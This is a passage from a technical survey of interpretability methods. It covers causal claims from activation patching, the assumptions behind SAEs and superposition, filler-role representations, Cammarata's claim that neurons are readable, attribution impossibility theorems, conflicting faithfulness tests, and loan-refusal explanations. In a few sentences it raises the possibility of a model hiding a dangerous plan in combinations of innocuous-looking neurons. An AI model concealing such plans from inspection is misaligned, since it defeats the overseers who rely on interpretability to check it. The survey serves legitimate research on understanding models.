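For many claims about concepts, we still can't answer third-rung, or counterfactual, questions. For example, we can't tell whether the rating would have changed if the model had taken the review as sarcastic until we know which activations would represent that reading. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when activation patching amounts to counterfactual reasoning in transformers.

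The same difficulty applies to claims that a component is necessary. Barez and colleagues test necessity by ablating the component and checking whether the behaviour disappears. They test sufficiency by inserting the component's activation from a normal run into a run that lacks the relevant information and checking whether the behaviour appears. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual, which ablation can't establish on its own. Ablation shows whether the output for one recorded input depended on the component, given what replaced it, but it doesn't show that every possible mechanism for the behaviour needs that component.

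Attribution methods for input variables are also hard to place on the ladder. LIME and SHAP (the family that includes Kernel SHAP) hide or change part of the input and rerun the model, which is an intervention if the question is about the model. Joshi and colleagues classify both as purely associational, although their own table puts changes to the prompt on the second rung. Their classification makes sense only if the question is about the world that produced the data.

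### How often the wording exceeds the evidence

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung each method reached with the rung the paper's wording suggested. The wording was on a higher rung in 47 to 54% of the claims. For example, papers reported probing results with verbs that imply the model uses the information.

These figures are rough. Language models did most of the annotation, with some human oversight. Claude Opus 4.5 made the initial judgements, and seven language models then classified all the claims again. Their agreement on the size of the gap was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The study also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The authors say the study measures how a reader might interpret the wording, not what the researchers believed.

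Another problem is that the coding rules place the phrase "the circuit" on the third rung because it implies that no other circuit exists. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Joshi and colleagues explain that uniqueness is a separate issue from rungs, because interventions can be the right kind of evidence and still fail to rule out alternatives. Dropping the cases that depended only on such phrases or on conventional verbs gives the lower figure of 47%, so this problem does not account for most of the gap.

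### The assumptions behind causal claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a separate paper despite the title, start from a convention in econometrics. An economist who claims that a policy caused an effect is expected to state the assumptions under which the data support that claim. Lin and Liu want the same from interpretability researchers, and they list the assumptions for four families of methods:

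| Method family | Assumptions |
| --- | --- |
| Activation patching | The chosen components account for every causal pathway. Patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits. The output measure captures the property of interest. |
| SAEs | The dictionary matches the model's own features and is not an arbitrary rotation of them. No entry splits into simpler ones. Each entry stands for one concept. Together the entries cover every feature with a causal role. |
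| Causal abstraction | The match between the network and the algorithm survives intervention. The search for an alignment finds a real match and not a statistical artefact. |
| Probing with ablation | The concept sits in single neurons or a small subspace. Ablation removes all of it. The change in behaviour reflects that concept. |

If the adding network keeps a spare copy of a + b, a researcher who ablates one copy and assumes this removed all the information will wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use a + b.

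Lin and Liu's main complaint is that papers report a good score where they should defend an assumption. They summarise this as "Validation is not identification." For instance, a large patching effect shows that the output changed, but not that the effect travelled along the proposed pathway.

Matching each assumption to a claim makes the list more useful. The claim "inserting this activation changed the answer on these prompts" does not require the activation to be part of a complete circuit, but the claim "this circuit is how the model does it" does. Interchange interventions test whether the match between network and algorithm survives intervention, at least for the swaps that a researcher tries, so that entry is not really an assumption.

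### Two audits

Lin and Liu first examined ten papers, chosen to cover the four families. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The other four stated none. No paper tested whether its assumptions could be false, although three examined how sensitive their results were. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without discussing what else the claim required, and three did so in part. The remaining two distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were about how interpretability methods fail.

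The second audit covered 30 papers and had two coders, who again recorded no dedicated section. Under a strict rule, they counted 19 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, and under a permissive rule they counted 26. The 19 included all six SAE papers and all three causal abstraction papers, but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published work on misleading patching results has made researchers in that area more careful.

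They admit several limits. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is in the field, and only one person coded the papers. The coders in the second audit worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and they disagreed a good deal. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a score for an assumption. When another coder recoded the 30 papers, agreement with the earlier strict coding on disclosure was only 0.08.

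The finding of no dedicated sections in 30 papers does not survive these problems, although Lin and Liu think it does. An abstract almost never mentions whether the paper has such a section, and only the audit of ten papers looked at the main texts. The evidence for this finding is therefore ten papers, coded by one person.

Researchers may also have considered the issue without giving it a section. Wang and colleagues (2023) found a circuit for sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Lin and Liu criticize them for not addressing the possibility of parallel pathways, but Joshi and colleagues cite the same paper to support the point that other pathways may be equally sufficient.

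The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the counts. Lin and Liu propose that a paper state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text would list the assumptions, test at least one or describe a result that would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. A paper that makes no causal claim would only have to say so. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate and ask reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from a perfunctory checklist.

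## The view that each method assumes a picture of how networks store information

Most of the assumptions that Lin and Liu list for SAEs are claims about the network itself, for example that each dictionary entry stands for one concept. The third view of a common foundation uses such claims to compare methods: it asks what a network's representations must be like for each method to work.

### Directions and superposition

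The most widely shared picture is the linear representation hypothesis. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept that is present. SAEs use a slightly richer version, in which each concept has a direction d and a strength z:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

In both versions a concept always contributes along the same direction, whatever else is present.

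The superposition hypothesis adds that there are more of these directions than dimensions, so they have to overlap. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features along directions 120 degrees apart. A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction (multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results). If one feature is present at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two errors. If two features are present at that strength, their readings both fall to 0.5. If all three are, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if no features were present.

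Superposition works only when few features are present at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress features into a layer with fewer dimensions than features, then reconstruct them. When each feature was rarely present, the networks stored more features than the layer had dimensions.

Their work offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and gave researchers a reason to stop using neurons as the unit of study. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer and extracted many interpretable features.

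Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though. If a layer with two neurons stores one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, but there are only two features in two dimensions. Rotating the axes would separate the features without a larger dictionary. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three alternatives to superposition. The other two are that the network stores features nonlinearly, or that it represents combinations without a separate feature for each.

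The amount of superposition may also vary within a model. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports that many neurons in the early layers of language models respond to many unrelated word fragments, while single neurons in later layers seem to encode some features, such as whether a text is Python code. The idea that networks represent features as directions also has some theoretical support. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) starts from a result that networks trained to classify recover the underlying features up to a linear transformation, though this applies only to classifiers that meet the theorem's conditions.

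### What probes, steering and SAEs need

| Method | What must be true of the representations |
| --- | --- |
| Reading single neurons | The feature lies along one neuron |
| Linear probe | A flat boundary separates activations with the property from those without it |
| Steering with a fixed vector | The same change to an activation means the same thing, whatever else is present |
| SAE | Activations are sums of a few directions from one dictionary, and the encoder can tell which ones |

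Probes assume the least about how a network stores information. Suppose a network stores the seasons on a circle, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). A linear probe can identify spring without error by checking whether the second number is above 0.5.

Suppose a researcher wants a steering vector for "one season later". Going from winter to spring adds (−1, 1). Adding the same vector to summer gives (−2, 1), which is still closest to summer. The step from summer to autumn is the opposite vector, (1, −1). The correct edit is a quarter turn, which no fixed vector can produce. Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind for days of the week and months of the year in real language models.

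An SAE could give each season its own entry and reconstruct all four activations perfectly. But the list of entries alone would not show that the seasons form a cycle. To see that, the researcher would also have to look at how the entries are arranged.

Of the methods in the table, only the SAE depends on the idea of superposition. A probe or a steering vector concerns one property, so the number of other properties doesn't matter as long as they don't interfere too much. An SAE has to account for the whole activation, and superposition is the usual reason for giving it more entries than the activation has dimensions. Some projects depend on both pictures. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) took directions from an SAE and steered GPT-4o along one of them.

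### What an encoder has to know

An SAE's decoder adds up dictionary entries, as in the formula for h. Its encoder infers the strengths of those entries from the activation, usually in a single step. Most of the assumptions enter through the encoder.

Suppose a dictionary has two entries, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), each of length 1. If both are present at strength 1, the activation is (1.8, 0.6). An encoder that takes dot products gets 1.8 for the first entry and 0.8·1.8 + 0.6·0.6 = 1.8 for the second. Both readings are too high by 0.8, because each dot product also includes the overlap between the two entries.

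A bias of −0.8 corrects the readings to 1 and 1. But if only the first entry is present, the activation is (1, 0), the dot products are 1 and 0.8, and the corrected readings are 0.2 and 0. The first reading should be 1, but the bias subtracts interference from the second entry, which is absent. This encoder therefore assumes that the two entries always appear together at strength 1.

Other encoders build in other assumptions. TopK keeps the K largest readings and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU leaves readings above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

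| Encoder | Both present (correct: 1 and 1) | Only the first present (correct: 1 and 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dot products with ReLU | 1.8 and 1.8 | 1 and 0.8 |
| The same with a bias of −0.8 | 1 and 1 | 0.2 and 0 |
| Dot products with TopK, K = 1 | 1.8 for one, 0 for the other | 1 and 0 |
| Dot products with TopK, K = 2 | 1.8 and 1.8 | 1 and 0.8 |
| Dot products with JumpReLU, threshold 0.9 | 1.8 and 1.8 | 1 and 0 |

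TopK correctly identifies which entries are present only if K equals the number present. JumpReLU identifies them correctly in both columns but overstates their strengths when both entries are present.

The encoder can use weights that differ from the dictionary directions. The weights (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) give 1 and 1 in the first case and 1 and 0 in the second, without a bias. Each weight vector is at right angles to the other dictionary entry, so that entry doesn't interfere with its output. Such vectors exist whenever the entries are linearly independent, meaning that no entry is a linear combination of the others.

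That solution no longer works under superposition. Suppose we add a third entry, (0, 1). The second entry is now 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the third, so the activation (0.8, 0.6) can be explained by the second entry alone or by the other two together. The sparsity penalty is 1 for the second entry alone and 1.4 for the other two, so minimizing it selects the second entry. A ReLU encoder can make the same selection with weights (2.5, 2.5) and a bias of −2.5, which give a reading for the second entry of 1 when it is present alone at strength 1 and 0 when either of the others is. But if the first entry is present alone at strength 2, the reading for the second is 2.5 when it should be 0. The encoder now relies on features being rare and on their strengths staying within a narrow range.

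### Encoders as projections

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, turned this kind of observation into a general account. An encoder first computes v = Wᵀx + b, where x is the activation, and then applies a simple function to v. They describe that function as a projection, which replaces v with the nearest point in some set S:

z = the point π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

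For ReLU, S contains all lists with no negative numbers. The nearest such list to (3, 2, −1) is (3, 2, 0). For TopK, S contains the lists with no negative numbers and at most K numbers above zero, so with K = 1 the nearest list is (3, 0, 0). Hindupur and colleagues write JumpReLU as the sum of a ReLU and a step function. Each of the two is a projection, but their sum is not a projection onto one set.

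Training an SAE is then one optimisation inside another. The outer one looks for a dictionary that reconstructs the activations with small, sparse strengths. Classical sparse coding allows any strengths for each activation, while an SAE can use only those its encoder can produce. Two SAEs with the same training objective can therefore learn different dictionaries because their encoders differ.

Hindupur and colleagues work out which concepts suit an encoder by looking at the region of activations on which one entry is active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so an entry can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept from all the others. With TopK, an entry is active only if it is among the K largest, so its region is a set of pyramids spreading out from a point. TopK therefore suits concepts that differ in angle. Because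 K is the same for every activation, TopK also works best if all concepts need the same number of entries.

There is evidence against both assumptions. Some concepts depend on the length of a vector as well as its direction. Truth may need only one dimension, but days of the week need two.

Suppose three concepts lie in the same direction from zero, at distances 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU entry can be active for the furthest concept alone, but any ReLU entry that is active for the middle one is also active for at least one of its neighbours. Keeping only the largest entry can separate all three. For example, if three entries compute 10, x + 8.5 and 2x + 6, where x is the distance from zero, a different entry is largest for each concept. TopK can therefore separate concepts at the same angle when its entries have different biases, so describing it as separating by angle is too narrow.

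### The four experiments

Hindupur and colleagues trained ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and their new design, SpaDE, on increasingly realistic data. They scored individual entries by F1, which is 1 if an entry is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else.

The simplest data were clusters of points in a plane, some closer to the origin than others. ReLU and JumpReLU entries reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but stayed below about 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK did moderately badly on both clusters, while SpaDE's best entries scored 1 on both.

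The next test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other SAEs used more entries for clusters with more dimensions and explained more than 80% of the variation in nearly all of them.

The remaining tests used trained networks. In small transformers that had learned an artificial grammar, the concepts were parts of speech, and TopK again needed a different K for each. In the image model DINOv2, the concepts were ten classes of photograph. SpaDE had the highest-scoring entries for every class, with a score of 1 for four of them, including French horns and gas pumps.

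A low F1 shows that no single entry stands for the concept, but several entries together may still encode it. For the three concepts on a line, one ReLU entry could be active above 1.5 and another above 2.5. The middle concept is then present when the first entry is active and the second isn't. A researcher who names entries one at a time would miss it, but a probe trained on all the entries could find it.

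### Points instead of directions

SpaDE gives each entry a landmark in activation space. Its encoder uses the squared distance between the activation and each landmark instead of a dot product, then projects the result onto the set of lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

With landmarks at 1, 2 and 3 on the line and a scale factor of 1, an activation of 2 gives the strengths (0, 1, 0), so the middle concept has its own entry. An activation of 2.25 gives (0, 0.75, 0.25), and these strengths recover the activation because 0.75·2 + 0.25·3 = 2.25.

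*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls these two pictures concepts as directions and concepts as points. A reconstruction can lie anywhere in the cone that the active entries span if concepts are directions, but it has to lie between the landmarks if they are points. The difference matters for curved concepts such as the circle of seasons. An ordinary SAE can capture the circle with a group of entries that span its plane, but those entries describe every other point in the plane equally well. An SAE with landmarks can place them around the circle, and linking each landmark to its neighbours recovers the ring.

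Using points takes many more dictionary entries than using directions when several features are present at once. Ten independent features that are each on or off need only ten directions, but they produce 1,024 combinations. None of these lies between the others, so exact reconstruction would take 1,024 landmarks. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on concepts that exclude each other. In their data, each photograph belongs to one class and each word to one part of speech. This favours SpaDE and leaves out the case that superposition addresses, where several features are present together. Their results are good evidence that the encoder determines which concepts an SAE can isolate, but not that SpaDE would do better on the mixed activations of a large language model, and they don't claim that it would. SAEs with the same encoder but different sizes also find different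 features, so matching the encoder to the data isn't enough to determine which features an SAE learns.

### Fillers and roles

The linear picture is also limited because a sum doesn't record the order of its terms. If "Anna" and "Tom" each have one vector, "Anna helped Tom" and "Tom helped Anna" produce the same activation. "Anna as subject" and "Anna as object" could have separate vectors, but then nothing indicates that both represent Anna, and every combination of word and position needs its own vector.

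Zhang and McCoy propose that networks bind fillers to roles. A filler is a piece of content, such as Anna, and a role is a place in a structure, such as the subject. Each has its own vector, and the representation is

h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

where f ⊗ r is the table of numbers obtained by multiplying every number in f by every number in r. The psychologist's name for this is a tensor product representation, and the idea is decades older than language models.

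The two overlapping directions from before can serve as roles, with (1, 0) for the subject and (0.8, 0.6) for the object. Suppose Anna is (1, 2) and Tom is (3, 1). "Anna helped Tom" is then a table with the rows (3.4, 1.8) and (2.8, 0.6). We can find the subject by taking the dot product of each row with (1, −4/3), the earlier weights at right angles to the object direction. This gives (1, 2), which is Anna. Using (0, 5/3) instead gives (3, 1), which is Tom.

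Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula, followed by a linear map, to the activations of real networks. In six small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, the output stage gave the right answer from the fitted activations 99.97% of the time. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the formula explained over 90% of the variation in the activations of models built to represent sentences, but the share may be as low as 60% for three language models.

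They then derived other methods from the fitted formula:

| Method | What it does to fillers and roles | How the derived version did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | Extracts the filler of one role | Largely matched trained probes, and did worse at the same positions |
| SAE | Has one entry for each pair of filler and role | Explained 96% of the variation on average, less than trained SAEs |
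| Activation patching | Swaps one filler and keeps the role | Correlated above 0.999 with ordinary patching |

These methods share an assumption about the activations but not a formula.

The evidence comes from easy cases. Zhang and McCoy supplied the fillers and roles by hand, and every sentence had the same form. The patching result is also weaker than it sounds. Swapping a subject has an effect mainly at the subject's own position in early layers and at the last word in later ones, so agreement elsewhere is easy to achieve. The derived version also starts from a real activation and changes only the subject's part, so it keeps most of what the formula fails to explain.

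It is also unclear how far the proposal departs from the linear hypothesis. The linear map turns each f ⊗ r into one vector, so h is still a sum of vectors, one for each pair. The proposal adds that the pairs share parts. The best test is whether a formula fitted without "chef as object" can predict that pair from other sentences with chefs and others with objects. Zhang and McCoy report that their fits generalised to held-out pairs in an experiment they describe as exploratory.

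### The claim that neurons were readable all along

SAEs, landmarks and fillers are all based on the assumption that a researcher has to translate activations before reading them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that this translation is mostly unnecessary. He says that most neurons have one connected meaning and that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition.

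The best-known evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says that it detects a V shape. That explanation leads to predictions that "cats and cars" does not. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of October 30 clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

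Instead of superposition, Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones during training. One language-model neuron responded to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron responded to unrelated things. Cammarata also blames poor architecture for neurons that are hard to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99 to 100% of them are with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data.

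The main figure for language models comes from a random sample of 500 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. Cammarata estimates that about 70% of the sample have one main meaning. His preliminary audit of the newer Qwen3-32B counts neuron "poles", treating a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main meaning and another 7% have two related jobs.

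With 500 neurons, the sampling error on 70% is only about four percentage points either way. The definition of a single meaning is a much larger source of uncertainty. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata worked on explained only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, but it counted a neuron as explained only if a short written explanation could predict its activity fairly accurately. Judging that a neuron has one main meaning is an easier standard, so thezvi's *I Can See Everything* is right to warn against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Leike, Wu and colleagues, also cautioned that its explanations described when neurons were active and not how the network produced that activity, and the same caution applies to "V shape".

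Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper was still to come when he published it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This criticism seems at least partly fair, because a person who tries hard enough can find something in common between almost any two things. A fair test would be to write down a neuron's description first, have someone else use it to predict which new inputs activate the neuron, and count the wrong predictions.

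Nanda also worries about completeness, the Hindustan Times reports. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a dangerous plan could depend on a combination of neurons that look harmless individually. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center is more pessimistic. He estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

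A model with readable neurons could still have superposition elsewhere. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons are all in its MLPs, and each one adds its own vector to the residual stream, which has 1,600 dimensions. If most of the neurons have distinct meanings, the residual stream receives far more kinds of information than it has dimensions, and a researcher reading it directly would still find overlapping directions.

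## The view that the right method depends on the question

On the fourth view, the right interpretability method depends on the question, so no single foundation could tell a user which method to choose. For example, Cammarata's readable neurons may satisfy a researcher who wants to know what each neuron responds to, but they don't help much to determine whether a model is hiding a dangerous plan. The strongest support for this view comes from a theorem about attribution scores, disagreements among tests of faithfulness, and Google DeepMind's experience with SAEs.

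### What complete scores leave out

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if an input changed a little. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help her, or a hospital whether its diagnostic model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for such questions, the scores from a large group of methods can be no more informative than a random guess.

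The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency axiom, except that the baseline can also be a whole dataset, in which case the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over that dataset. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of one-variable functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the method gives each variable the score it would get if its own function were the entire model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

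For a model of this kind and a single baseline b, the two conditions leave only one possible score for variable j:

fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(bⱼ)

The score depends on the function's values at two points and not on its slope at either. The table shows four functions of one variable, with the input at 2 and the baseline at 0.

| Function | Score | Output as x increases from 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 2 | rises |
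| 3x up to x = 1, then 4 − x | 2 | falls |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 2 | 2 | stays the same |
| x up to x = 1, then 2 − x | 0 | falls |

A positive score therefore doesn't show that increasing a variable would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't show that the model doesn't use the variable. The gradient distinguishes the first three functions, since it is 1, −1 and 0 respectively.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. Suppose she wants to know whether the output is rising or falling, and sees only a score of 2. The first two functions both have this score, so she has to treat them alike. If she answers "falling" with probability p, she is right about the first function with probability 1 − p and about the second with probability p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she guessed at random without looking at the score. The theorem concerns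 a test's performance on the least favourable models, so one such pair is enough to make the test no better than guessing.

The proof requires two more conditions. First, the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, as a black image nearly always does. One can then change the function between the two until the score takes any chosen value. Second, the model must come from a class rich enough to contain these changed functions, such as ReLU networks of reasonable size. The proof assumes continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete variables with more than a few values.

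They criticise a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. A trial either applies a criterion or drops it, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, but the inference is still unsafe. Suppose a criterion raises this measure by 1 when applied alone and lowers it by 1 when a second criterion is already applied. Its Shapley value is the average of the two effects, which is 0.

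Bilodeau and colleagues report that complete and linear methods can also fail on average. They studied average performance because a worst-case theorem would be less worrying if trained networks rarely resemble the bent functions in the table. They analyzed a distribution of polynomial models theoretically and ran experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets.

The theorem still leaves several ways to get an answer. Most methods correctly identify a linear model. If the question concerns an extremely small change, the gradient gives the answer. Complete and linear methods are unreliable even then, because their scores depend on the distant baseline. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. Runs at 1.9 and 2.1 would show the direction for every function in the table, although a finite number of runs can miss a narrow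 spike between the points tested.

Deng and colleagues' principle of complete allocation therefore makes it harder to predict the effect of a small change, because the scores must account for everything that happens between the baseline and the input. The theorem is a reason not to use one list of scores for every purpose, but different methods can still share a formula. For example, Han and colleagues' objective produces both the gradient and Integrated Gradients. Their no-free-lunch theorem had already ruled out a single explanation that suits every neighbourhood.

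### Tests of faithfulness that prefer opposite explanations

Once a user has a question, she might hope that a test of faithfulness would pick out the best explanation. But the tests also disagree, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved. Two common tests come from DeYoung and colleagues (2020). They apply to explanations that simply name a set R of input variables, and they use the score s that the model gives to its own prediction:

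- Sufficiency is s(all variables) − s(only R). Lower is better, because R should be enough to keep the score high.
- Comprehensiveness is s(all variables) − s(all except R). Higher is better, because removing R should lower the score.

Suppose that

s = 0.8·(x₁ or x₂) + 0.2·x₃

where "x₁ or x₂" is 1 if at least one of them is present. All three are present, so s is 1.

| Explanation | Score with only these variables | Score without them | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
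| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

Among one-variable explanations, x₁ is best by sufficiency and x₃ is best by comprehensiveness. Both results are correct about the model. Keeping only x₁ preserves most of the score, but removing only x₁ changes nothing because x₂ compensates for it. The two measures still disagree when explanations can have two variables. The best pair is then x₁ and x₃ by sufficiency, and x₁ and x₂ by comprehensiveness.

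Shanklin and colleagues prove the general point with four variables and three competing explanations. They add a third test, infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation's scores predict the effect of changing the input. A different explanation scores best on each test. Their model's score never falls when a variable is added, so the disagreement doesn't depend on strange behaviour in the model.

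### The faithfulness functional

To locate the source of such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues write every test in one form:

Faithfulness of e = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, and ν determines the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs to compare with the original. The assessment ℓ is a rule for what counts in the explanation's favour in each comparison. The aggregation A combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. They fit eight published tests into this form, and each version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Six of them are:

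| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the named variables | The score should stay high | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named variables | The score should fall | One comparison |
| AOPC | Alter the highest-ranked variables, adding more at each step | The score should fall | Average |
| PGU | Add noise to the variables outside the highest-ranked set | The score should not change | Average |
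| Infidelity | Change the input at random | The explanation should predict the change in score | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of a fixed size with baseline values | Pair the fall in score with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |

The choice of comparisons alone can reverse a verdict. For the model above, occlusion gives the three variables 0, 0 and 0.2, while the Shapley value gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Faithfulness correlation requires the user to decide how many variables to replace at a time:

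| Variables replaced at a time | Correlation for occlusion | Correlation for the Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1 | −1 |
| Two | −1 | 1 |

Replacing x₁ or x₂ alone has no effect, as occlusion predicts, but replacing both lowers the score by 0.8, as the Shapley value predicts. With only three variables, the correlations are bound to be extreme. They would be less extreme in larger models, but the number of variables replaced together could still determine which method performs better.

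Shanklin and colleagues argue that tests of faithfulness disagree because researchers share one idea of faithfulness but specify it differently. They favor this over two other possible reasons, that researchers hold rival ideas of faithfulness or that they agree on the exact quantity but measure it with different errors. All eight tests check an explanation against the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy, but they differ in the meaning they assign to the explanation. A list of variables can mean that these variables are enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on them, and researchers must choose between these meanings before they can check the list's accuracy. Faithfulness is therefore a single, incompletely specified requirement, and the purpose of an explanation has to determine the rest.

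The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. The definition of the functional admits only tests that use the model's scores on inputs, so the eight tests had to share that standard. It excludes tests that retrain the model and doesn't cover tests that alter activations, such as interchange interventions. Shanklin and colleagues mention one example of a rival idea, that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. They limit their conclusion to attributions and sets of input variables. Within that scope, the functional does for tests what Covert and colleagues' three choices did for methods that remove variables, but it doesn't show that researchers who study circuits mean the same thing by "faithful".

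### The reasons for refusing a loan

The functional shows which choices a user has to make but not how to make them. Shanklin and colleagues work through a case in which the law and the purpose of the explanation might help. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The rule is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their applications or spot errors in them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that the duty applies in full when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the legal requirements remain in force.

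Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons. Their procedure groups related variables into factors such as credit history and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then divides the difference in predicted risk among the factors and names the few with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that choosing factors this way is equivalent to maximising a version of faithfulness correlation. To compute this correlation, one replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, then correlates the fall in predicted risk with the fraction of the named factors in each group. Groups are drawn with probabilities proportional to the Kernel SHAP weights. The procedure therefore contains a test of faithfulness, and one can ask what justifies each part of that test.

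The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, which is some reason to compare her with someone who only just qualified. She might match that person on income and fall short only on missed payments, yet fall short of a very strong applicant mainly on income. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every variable. The official interpretation of the regulation gives two examples, a comparison with people at or just above the passing score and a comparison with all applicants, so the law permits a reference near the threshold but doesn't require one.

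Questions about joint effects are harder to settle. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments and recent credit inquiries each raise the score on their own, by 3 and 2.5 respectively.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if corrected alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
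| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Correcting both would lower the risk by 5.5, while correcting late payments and the use of credit would lower it by 7. If the lender had recorded the use of credit wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that record.

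Ranking factors by their individual effects isn't a general solution either, because it misses factors that duplicate each other, as occlusion does. If the model adds a single penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports some choices of reference but doesn't settle how to treat joint effects. They don't assess the other two parts of the test.

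The fourth view applies only when the question is precise enough to determine a method, and this case shows that some questions are not. "Which single correction would lower this applicant's risk most?" has a definite answer once the lender fixes the reference. "What were the principal reasons?" has no definite answer, because the law has more than one purpose and different purposes can support different rankings.

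### Judging methods by results on tasks

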